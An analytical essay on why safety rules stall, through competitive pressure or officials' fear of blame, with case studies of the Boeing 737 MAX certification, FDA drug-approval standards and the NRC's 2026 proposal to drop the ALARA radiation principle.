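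Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant has 100 staff hours a week and makes one unit per staff hour. If the staff spend 20 of those hours on improvements that raise output per hour by 1 percent a week, production drops to 80 units. The plant takes about 23 weeks to get back to 100 units a week and about 45 to make up for the lost units. After a year it makes about 134 units a week, while a rival that skipped the improvements still makes 100. But the rival makes more each week for the first five months, and a plant that can't sustain lower output than its rival for that long never gets the benefit.

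Managers may also draw the wrong lesson from a rise in output. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes managers who blame poor results on lazy workers and put them under more pressure. Output rises because the workers quietly drop improvement work, but the managers conclude that the workers had been lazy.

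In this account, the firm stagnates because it never gets round to adopting a better method that already exists. But if the neglected work includes maintenance, the firm's performance declines, which adds to the pressure. *The Capability Trap*, a later paper that applies the theory outside manufacturing, uses it to explain the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Rasmussen, describes how safe practice erodes. People can do almost any job in several ways and keep trying small variations. Managers encourage the cheaper ones and workers prefer the easier ones. People notice fairly quickly when the firm is losing money or they have too much to do, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident. Practice therefore drifts towards the limit of what is safe, even if the written rule never changes.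 Backup protections make the drift harder to see, because removing one has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different departments had each made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, docking and schedules to save time or money, and none of them could see how those decisions would combine.

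The evidence for this theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. Rasmussen relies on inquiries into Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. Because all four were disasters, they cannot show how often firms resist the same pressure. Rasmussen also blames "an aggressive, competitive environment", but the reactor at Chernobyl belonged to the Soviet state and had no competitors. Production targets can evidently have the same effect as competition. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a simulation, which confirms that the drift follows from Rasmussen's assumptions, but not that real organisations satisfy them.

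Rasmussen was doubtful about two common remedies: safety campaigns, which work only as long as somebody keeps them up, and extra safety margins, which people tend to use up. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the limit is and let them practise near it. At Reagan National Airport, a chart that marked the 75-foot gap between the helicopter route and the glide path would have helped show where the limit was.

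### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The MAX, which it certified in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative of that design. A completely new aircraft has to meet the latest airworthiness standards. The FAA's Changed Product Rule lets a manufacturer keep earlier standards for parts of a modified aircraft if the change is not significant, if the part is unaffected, or if the latest standard would add little to safety or be impractical. The MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of standards from 1967 and various later dates, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

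Under pressure from Airbus, Boeing updated the 737 instead of developing the all-new aircraft it had been considering, which would have taken years longer. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. In July 2011 American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered the A320neo, and Boeing launched the 737 MAX within weeks.

Airlines already employed thousands of 737 pilots, so a new model that those pilots could fly after a short computer course was worth more to an airline than one that required simulator sessions. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes avoiding this training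 as one of the programme's main principles. The pilots were an installed base in Farrell and Saloner's sense, and Boeing wanted the new aircraft to be compatible with them.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

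On October 29, 2018, false readings from one of these sensors caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

### What the investigators found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in deciding that the MAX did not need a new type certificate. It mostly criticized the rules themselves. Design methods had improved greatly since 1967, but the rules let Boeing leave some improvements out of the MAX on the grounds that they were impractical. The rules also had no criterion for when a design had become too old to support the latest safety standards. The guidance on which changes were big enough to require a new certificate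 focused on the aircraft's structure and did not count changes to software or to the crew's role.

The rules also required engineers to examine each change and whatever it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors affected MCAS, but they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so engineers did not have to examine them. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover the parts of an aircraft that affect a change.

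Like most aviation authorities, the FAA delegates some of its certification work, and Boeing employees approved much of the MAX on its behalf. The reviewers considered delegation acceptable if the authority supervises it properly. However, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, and its Boeing oversight office may have had too few specialists. There were also signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing engineers acting for the FAA. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilots' training needs did not fully understand the system either.

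After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its own approval of MCAS and found in a draft report that no regulations had been breached. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure seems right to treat this finding as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice in less than five months. The House staff also accuse the FAA of regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this would require evidence that Boeing had caused policy to shift away from the public interest, and the FAA's adherence to a rule that foreign authorities also use is not such evidence. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) notes that production pressures come first among the House report's five main factors.

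The MAX meets most of the test for stagnation. Newer standards existed, and the FAA had found them worth imposing on new designs. It is less clear whether they were worth the cost of redesigning an old one, and nobody has shown that full compliance would have prevented the crashes. The failure to have MCAS use a second sensor is easier to judge. The aircraft already carried one, and in December 2015 a Boeing engineer raised concerns about relying on a single sensor, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

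The first-mover argument explains quite well why Boeing chose a derivative. A manufacturer that designed an all-new aircraft would have lost years of orders to a rival that had only changed the engines. Strict approval of new designs also favours derivatives, but that is an effect of caution rather than competition. The argument does not explain the single sensor, because Boeing was not waiting for Airbus to move first. Rasmussen's drift explains the sensor better. MCAS began as a fairly mild system for high-speed turns, and Boeing later made it more powerful so that it would also work at low speeds. The safety analyses were not consistently updated to reflect these changes.

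The FAA had the power to apply its latest standards to every manufacturer, so the third premise looks weak in this case. But the FAA coordinates the Changed Product Rule with other countries' authorities, and if it had tightened the rule alone, it would probably have put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. Regulators can thus face a first-mover problem too, which may be why the reviewers wanted the FAA to revise the rule with its foreign counterparts.

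Competition does not explain every delay. In 2001 an advisory group recommended changes to the FAA's rule on analysing failures in aircraft systems. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review was still urging the FAA to adopt them, and the FAA issued the revised rule in August 2024. The process took more than twenty years, while detailed American safety regulations usually take six to ten years to develop, according to Rasmussen. The reviewers did not attribute the delay to rivalry between manufacturers, and the slow procedures that McGarity described are at least as likely a cause.

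### The reforms and their status in 2026

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly, and had accepted simulator training for pilots. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* records that the FAA also made Boeing reroute some wiring to meet the agency's separation standards and required airlines to test the sensors on each aircraft. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires more thorough safety assessments and more attention to how crews actually behave.

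Congress then made an exception for the two versions of the MAX that still lacked certification, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. Both would have needed major changes to meet newer standards for the warnings that pilots receive in an emergency, and a new law let Boeing certify them under the old standards, as AVweb's *MAX 10 Gets Certification Flight Test Nod* reported in 2023. This is a borderline case under the test for erosion, because the law removed no protection that 737 passengers already had but withheld one that Congress had meant to give them.

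The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 in October. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the larger model was the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 act, and it made nearly 1,000 test flights. Its approval also triggered the deadlines for a partial substitute for the newer warning standards. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have a system that deals with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to add both to the MAX aircraft they already fly.

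The FAA has kept more of the design approval work for itself. The FAA (2026) states that it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on the MAX 7's flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts. Certificates for individual aircraft leaving the factory are separate and do not approve a design, as Airways points out. The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and returned half of the work in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. In 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them under FAA oversight.

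These reforms have made the review of derivative models stricter, but manufacturers still build them. Both new models received amended type certificates, so their certification is still based on the 1967 approval.

### Whether competition rewards safety

Airlines don't want aircraft that crash, and a manufacturer that sells unsafe ones can lose customers to its rivals. Boeing's 737 MAX shows that unsafe products can also be expensive. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that regulators grounded the jet, Boeing's best seller, and that the company lost billions of dollars. KSL's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* reports that Boeing had expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023 and now expects to do so in 2027, while the competing Airbus A321neo has been in service since 2017.

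The aviation industry's general record also shows that competition does not always erode safety. Manufacturers and airlines compete fiercely, yet the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Regulators deserve some of the credit, but the record is not enough to determine how much.

In the two-firm example, customers who value safety raise the payoff of a firm that moves alone. If that payoff is 4 instead of 1, a firm needs to be only 50 percent sure that its rival will also move, and if it is more than 5, the firm does not need to be sure at all. But in the version where a firm that stays behind gets 8, one firm would adopt the new standard and the other would keep the old one, even if the lone mover got more than 5.

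However, customers can reward only what they know about. Airlines that ordered the MAX had no description of MCAS in their manuals, so they could not have preferred a safer version of it, but they could easily see the savings on pilot training. The financial penalty came after two crashes, and much of it resulted from the grounding, which regulators ordered. The penalty also faded. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* reported that by October 2026 Boeing had overtaken Airbus in annual sales, with three years left before the deadline for updating the sensor systems on existing MAX aircraft.

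## Stagnation caused by excessive caution

A regulator with no competitors can still keep a rule that is stricter than the evidence supports. The usual explanation is that officials are blamed for approving harmful products but rarely for refusing good ones. Journalists can trace an injury to the official who approved the product, while people who go without a good product rarely find out. Officials who try to avoid blame therefore refuse too often. Strict rules also accumulate because one bad accident may be enough to tighten a rule, whereas relaxing it takes evidence that nothing will go wrong.

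FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) applies this argument to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. Newspapers write about people killed by a bad drug, but those who died for lack of a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard".

Refusals are sometimes visible, though. People with a fatal disease often know which experimental drug they are waiting for, and some of them organise. The events that prompt American agencies to act favour tighter rules, although rulemaking procedure itself does not. The mine explosion at Farmington led to dozens of proposed safety rules, and it is hard to think of an event that would lead an agency to repeal as many.

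### Blame and the decision to approve

Suppose an official believes that a product has a probability p of being harmful. Approving a harmful product brings blame B, and refusing a good one brings blame b. The expected blame is pB for approving and (1 − p)b for refusing, so an official who cares only about blame approves when

pB < (1 − p)b, which means p < b/(B + b).

If the blame for approving something harmful equals the blame for rejecting something harmless, the official approves anything with less than a 50 percent chance of being harmful. If the blame for harm is nine times as great, the cut-off falls to 10 percent.

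The cut-off determines how much evidence the official demands. Suppose a product starts with a 50 percent chance of being harmful, and a favourable study is four times as likely if the product is safe. Each favourable study divides the odds of harm by four, so the chance of harm falls to 20 percent after one study, 5.9 percent after two, 1.5 percent after three and 0.4 percent after four.

| Blame for harm, compared with blame for wrongful refusal | Cut-off | Favourable studies needed |
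|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 9 times as great | 10% | 2 |
| 99 times as great | 1% | 4 |

Caution is excessive only when the ratio of blame for approving a harmful product to blame for refusing a good one exceeds the ratio of the actual losses. If a harmful product does nine times as much damage as a good one does good, 10 percent is the right cut-off for the chance of harm, for the public as well as the official. If it does three times as much, the right cut-off is 25 percent, and an official who expects ninefold blame wrongly refuses every product between 10 and 25 percent. To show that a rule is too strict, a critic therefore has to estimate the losses on both sides, not only show that officials fear scandal.

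Officials can usually ask for another study instead of refusing outright. This probably attracts even less blame, because there is no decision yet to criticize.

### Proof of safety before any trial

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a regulator who demands proof of safety before anyone may use a technology prevents the experience that would supply the proof. His *Trial Without Error* (1979), a response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, attacks a standard he summed up as "No trials without guarantees against error". People find out how a technology fails mostly by using it. Early models are unreliable, users discover the defects, and later models are safer. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors remain uncorrected.

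Rare drug side effects illustrate the problem. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of producing no cases. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, researchers would have to give it to about 30,000 people, and a trial that large begins to resemble ordinary use.

Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation tries to prevent harm before it occurs, while resilience relies on building the knowledge and resources to recover from it. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky explain in an Econlib article that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's 1990 review of the book, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people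 can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In other cases, he wanted regulators to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than by whether it does any harm.

Short accepts that some risks are necessary for long-term safety but objects that Wildavsky says little about who bears them. The people injured by an error may not be the ones who benefit from the lesson. Short also rejects Wildavsky's inference that, because society has become safer while adopting new technologies, their safety benefits must outweigh their dangers. Some of the improvement came from scientific research, public health monitoring, and government action taken before harm occurred.

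Clinical trials are a compromise between the two strategies, since some volunteers face the risk before everyone else does. Wildavsky himself recommended testing unknown risks on a small scale. His argument therefore shows only that drug trials can become so demanding that they do more harm than the errors they prevent would, not that they are a mistake. It is stronger against reactor licensing, because a new design can't build an operating record without a licence.

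### When precaution is justified

The precautionary principle comes in several strengths. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) considers the weakest versions sensible, which allow regulators to act against a danger before they have decisive evidence of it. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. This requirement is easiest to defend when it applies only to irreversible harm on a very large scale.

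*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) starts from the example of a gambler who loses everything and so cannot keep playing. People who find a small risk of ruin acceptable once tend to accept it again. If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance reaches 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and 95 percent after 30,000. Since no later gain can make up for ruin, Taleb and colleagues treat the harm as infinite and conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply.

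Past experience is also a poor guide to some hazards. Body weight has thin tails, meaning no single person is heavy enough to change the average of a large group much. Wealth has fat tails, so one billionaire can have more than thousands of other people combined. When losses have fat tails, a single loss can exceed all the earlier ones combined, and the record looks reassuring until it happens. Taleb and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis as an example, because bankers had relied on data from two calm decades.

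Treating ruin as infinitely harmful, however, gives no guidance when refusing a technology also carries some small chance of ruin, for example because the technology would have stopped a pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so somebody has to compare the probabilities after all. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that nature has survived billions of years of its own variations, so its ordinary risks are negligible. That helps with a choice between a new technology and an undisturbed ecosystem, but less with a choice between two human-made risks, which is often what advocates and opponents of AI moratoria disagree about.

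Taleb and colleagues restrict the precautionary principle to harm that can spread through a whole system. They place nuclear energy largely outside it because they regard the possible damage as more limited and better understood. By their standard, a regulator is too cautious if it keeps a ban after analysis has shown that the harm would stay local.

Most medicines fall outside the argument too. A bad drug can kill many people, but doctors can stop prescribing it. A better defence of strict drug approval is that a scandal can destroy trust in other medicines. As an invented example, suppose a drug has a 90 percent chance of helping 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance of harming 1,000. On average it helps 900 and harms 100, which favours approval. If the harm would also cause a scandal that led 10,000 people to give up other medicines they need, the expected number harmed rises to 1,100 and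 refusal becomes the better choice. In that case, an official's fear of scandal serves the public. Defenders of a strict rule still need evidence that the loss of trust would be that large, and long delays may also reduce trust in the regulator.

### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug whose maker had not shown it to be safe. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted to stop companies from selling ineffective drugs at high prices, but Congress might not have acted without thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, although some American doctors had received it for experiments. The 1962 amendments mostly addressed a different problem. They required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over clinical testing and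 removed the time limit. A new drug now stayed off the market until the FDA approved it, whereas previously it could be sold if the FDA did not act in time.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure whether patients gained from the 1962 drug amendments. The number of new chemical entities, or drugs with an active ingredient never sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman modeled the number of new drugs using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model, fitted to data from 1948–62, predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments had an effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times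 as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

If most of the missing drugs were useless, their absence was a benefit. Peltzman reasoned that demand for useless drugs should fall within a few years, as doctors and patients learn that they don't work. But the new drugs of 1960–62 had the same average share of prescriptions in their markets, 8.3 percent, four years after their introduction as after one year. From small differences in prices and sales, Peltzman estimated that a year's new drugs had been worth about $43 million to consumers in their first year, while only $0.4 million was wasted on ineffective ones. Including the benefits over later years, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers a net $330 to $400 million for each year's lost drugs, roughly equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

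Peltzman checked this result against the judgement of experts. Many hospitals had committees to choose their drugs. Hospitals at first bought far less of the new drugs than other customers did, but had nearly caught up after four years. Peltzman suggested that hospitals might have feared the publicity that follows a mistake affecting many patients, which is a form of the blame argument. Expert committees in California and Illinois were no more likely to put a drug on their state's approved list if it had passed the stricter review. The American Medical Association's evaluations were less favourable to Peltzman's case. By a deliberately harsh count, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or had a cheaper or better alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70.

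The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that patients and doctors learn from experience. Many people recover without treatment, so a doctor who prescribes a useless drug will see some patients get better. Demand for the drug could then stay steady for years, just as it would for an effective one. Controlled trials exist mainly to correct this mistake. Peltzman's model also rests on only 15 annual observations and can't separate the effects of the amendments from those of other changes around 1962, including the caution that thalidomide must have caused among companies. He leaves out any gain in drug safety, which he treated in a longer study, and warns readers to take the estimates only as orders of magnitude.

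The evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate of what patients lost is much less certain. According to Cato Institute research from 1985, the cost of developing a drug rose to about $24 million by 1976, at least ten times its level in the early 1960s, and development times grew from a couple of years to most of a decade. But higher costs and fewer drugs don't prove that the new standard was too strict, because that judgment requires weighing the two kinds of error against each other.

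### The best error rate for each disease

Researchers usually design a drug trial so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whether the disease is mild or fatal. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) instead looked for the limit and trial size that would minimise the expected harm to patients, for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

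Their model counts the side effects of an ineffective drug, the harm of going without an effective one, and the harm to patients while the trial runs. It rates a disease's severity from 0 to 1, based on how many patients die and how disabled the others are, and gives every drug's side effects a rating of 0.07. The model assumes that a drug has a 50% chance of working before its trial begins.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
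|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The model applies the official's decision rule but replaces blame with harm to patients. After the trial, the rule is to approve a pancreatic cancer drug if the chance that it is useless is below 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91 percent. For prostate cancer, the cut-off is about 42 percent.

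The published version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By the 2015 figures, the usual 2.5 percent threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, which account for about three-quarters of all cases. FEE cites the 2015 paper to support its view that the FDA is "far too conservative", but that view fits the deadliest diseases much better than the most common ones.

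These results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs entering such a trial work. Even under that assumption, about 22 percent of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed at the recommended limit would be useless. If only one candidate in ten worked, the model would recommend a limit of about 4 percent for pancreatic cancer, close to the usual standard. A lenient limit could also lower the share of drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to test drugs they had little faith in. The model also leaves out loss of public trust. Its most robust result is that a single limit can't suit every disease, because that follows from the large differences in severity.

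Earlier trials give regulators some evidence of how likely a drug is to work. The FDA has issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine such evidence with a new trial's results. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's decision to describe the starting estimate as information from before the study rather than as a subjective belief.

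### American drug approval in 2026

For decades the FDA generally interpreted the 1962 law as requiring two successful trials. If an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, it has a 0.06 percent chance of passing two independent ones. A 0.06 percent limit is stricter than the best limit for any of the 25 diseases, including those for which a single trial at 2.5 percent would be too lenient.

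In 1997, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, but the agency made this its default only in February 2026. Prasad and Makary announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) while they were senior FDA officials. Confirmatory evidence can come from sources such as animal studies, related drugs or patients' records.

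The FDA's formal two-trial default had lagged well behind practice. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies supporting an approval was one, so for many companies the rule was less of an obstacle than it seemed. Kaplan worries that approvals now rest on weaker evidence of safety and effectiveness. A related concern is that most cancer drug approvals for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses based on surrogate endpoints, which stand in for direct benefits such as longer life, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

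Whether the new default is adaptation or erosion depends on the confirmatory evidence. Without it, moving from two trials to one makes an ineffective drug 40 times as likely to pass. Prasad and Makary argued that better technology lets the FDA and companies concentrate on one high-quality trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Such a trial would be the kind of better safeguard that adaptation requires, but the FDA would have to insist on it in each case. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) points out that the new default also covers common diseases, and Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend more demanding trials for some of these.

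Rare diseases test the blame argument. Their patients are few but easy to identify, and their families often campaign, so an official who refuses a drug can expect more blame than usual. If the argument is right, standards should loosen early for these diseases, and they did in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 the FDA introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for diseases with too few patients for a randomised trial. BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* reports that the agency followed in October 2026 with a broader framework for rare diseases, only 5 percent of which have an approved treatment. Another possible reason for the change is that large trials are impossible for many of these diseases.

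The FDA's requirements can also change with its personnel. Makary and Prasad had insisted that the company uniQure run a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, with sham surgery for the control group. After they left, the FDA decided that the existing data were sufficient for a review, and uniQure applied for approval in September 2026 (BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*). As of December 1, some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Companies planning a trial that takes years can't rely on a standard that changes with the officials in charge, even though such a standard isn't stagnant.

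The FDA still refuses drugs when it finds the evidence too weak. It rejected ivonescimab for some patients with previously treated lung cancer, partly because the trial did not show a statistically significant gain in survival. It also doubted that the results applied to Americans, because 93 percent of the events behind the main result on tumour progression occurred in China. The agency recommended a new trial in several regions, according to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*. If the drug works, patients will wait longer for it, but the refusal spares them the side effects of a treatment that may not prolong their lives.

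## Telling the two causes apart, and how one leads to the other

Anyone who wants to revive a stalled rule has to know why it stalled, because the two causes need different remedies. A joint deadline can free firms that are waiting for one another, but it won't help an official who expects blame for every accident. Changing how officials are judged won't help a firm whose rivals undercut it. Three questions can help identify the cause.

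| Question | Competitive stagnation | Precautionary stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Would participants accept the revision if it bound all of them at once? | Yes, although none will move alone | Usually, and some would move alone if officials let them |
| Would officials accept it if both errors brought them equal blame? | Perhaps, but firms would still wait for one another | Yes |
| Who objects, and what do they lose? | Firms, which lose ground to rivals | Officials, who lose their protection from blame |

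"Equal" blame here means blame in proportion to the harm.

The first two questions are hypothetical, so we have to infer the answers from behaviour. A firm risks little by saying it wants a binding rule when nobody is about to write one, so how it lobbies once a draft exists is better evidence. Judged by what they did, Toyota was not waiting for its rivals when it petitioned for its headlamps, whereas Boeing updated the 737 in response to Airbus. For officials, the best evidence is how they behave when the blame they face changes, as it does when patients start to campaign or a president starts to penalise delay.

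If the answer to both questions is no, the revision may be a bad one, or someone may be profiting from the current rule.

### Why strictness is a poor guide

Competition is not always to blame when rules are too weak, nor is caution always to blame when they are too strict.

Established firms sometimes defend strict rules because they keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler showed how small, organised groups obtain regulation that benefits them. Bruce Yandle added that these groups often have sincere allies, and called such coalitions "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance, applies both ideas to AI legislation and points out that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and new entrants.

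Suppose a rule costs every firm $10 million a year. That is $10 per unit for an established firm that sells a million units, but $200 per unit for a newcomer that sells 50,000. If the lack of newcomers lets the established firm charge $15 more per unit, it gains a net $5 million a year from the rule. It will therefore oppose repeal, even if repeal applies to every firm at once and however brave the officials are. The rule is too strict for commercial reasons, but a joint deadline would not help because no firm is waiting for a rival to move first. Only the third question in the table reveals this.

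It is easier to allege that a large firm has an ulterior motive for backing a strict rule than to prove it, since the firm may think the hazard is real. The allegation needs the kind of evidence that Carpenter and Moss require to show regulatory capture.

Caution can also preserve a test that is too weak. Suppose an old inspection method finds 800 of every 1,000 defective parts and a new one finds 950, but the old method would have caught 20 of the 50 that the new one misses. An official who switches methods prevents 170 failures that the old method would have let through, though nobody will ever trace those to the decision. The 20 new failures can be traced to it, because records will show that the previous test would have caught each one. An official who fears blame keeps the old test, which lets through 150 more defective parts than the new one would.

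### Radiation and the word "reasonable"

Whether American nuclear regulation is too cautious depends on the rule, even though it looks like a clear case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors and regulates most civilian uses of radioactive material, including in hospitals. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026) blames "decades of stagnation and regulatory paralysis" for the nuclear industry's decline.

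The NRC bases its radiation rules on the **linear no-threshold model**, which assumes that any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. A common round figure is one fatal cancer per 2,000 rem (a unit of radiation dose). On this model, giving 10,000 people 0.1 rem each does the same expected harm as giving 200 people 5 rem each, because both add up to 1,000 person-rem, or half a death on average.

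If no dose is harmless, a dose limit alone can't determine how much protection is enough. The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, and someone who received that much every year for 40 years would have roughly a 10 percent chance of dying from a resulting cancer. The NRC therefore also expects its licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle from the 1970s known as ALARA. Under ALARA, licensees should keep adding protection as long as it is worth its cost.

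An invented example shows what difference the word "reasonably" makes. Workers at a planned plant would receive 800 person-rem over its lifetime. Each layer of shielding costs $500,000 and halves the remaining dose. The table uses a figure from a 2022 NRC report of $5,200 per person-rem avoided, which works out to about $10 million per death prevented.

| Layer | Person-rem avoided | Value of the reduction |
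|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $2,080,000 |
| 2 | 200 | $1,040,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $520,000 |
| 4 | 50 | $260,000 |
| 5 | 25 | $130,000 |

A designer who follows ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") as written stops after three layers, but one who reads it as "as low as possible" adds a fourth and fifth, which cost $1 million for $390,000 of benefit.

In its draft rule, quoted in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the NRC says people have often read the principle in the second way. The article also quotes the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, which complains that ALARA in practice often means minimising the dose instead of weighing costs and benefits. The blame argument explains this well. An inspector who accepts three layers may one day have to explain to a worker with cancer why three were reasonable, while only the person paying for a fourth layer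 is likely to object to it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that designers of new reactors were trying to hit "a moving target", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Nieh expected little to change at existing plants and hospitals, whose procedures are long settled.

### The proposal of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump called for an overhaul of the NRC in Executive Order 14300. He dismissed both the linear model and ALARA as lacking a sound scientific basis and told the agency to reconsider them. In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping the model and the existing dose limits but deleting ALARA.

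As Zhang describes the proposal, employers would still have to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor individual doses above 0.5 rem. The NRC would no longer expect employers to minimise doses below the 5-rem limit. They could show that more protection would be unreasonably expensive, and the draft gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example threshold. The NRC could also permit higher doses case by case.

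The linear model does not meet the first condition for stagnation, because nobody has specified a replacement that regulators could use. The draft acknowledges that research on cells has complicated the straight-line model, but it finds no alternative with scientific consensus. ALARA does meet the condition. The NRC already had a price per person-rem, so a revision that gave inspectors a stopping point had been available for years.

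That more modest revision would have kept the principle and attached a number to it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the NRC has reaffirmed that every dose carries risk while discarding the principle that follows from it, and predicts that companies will save money on shielding. The NRC (2026) replies that ALARA adds cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit, and that the limits are already well below the levels associated with known health effects. This reply is hard to reconcile with a model in which harm has no lower threshold. The reason for using a model was that small risks are hard to measure.

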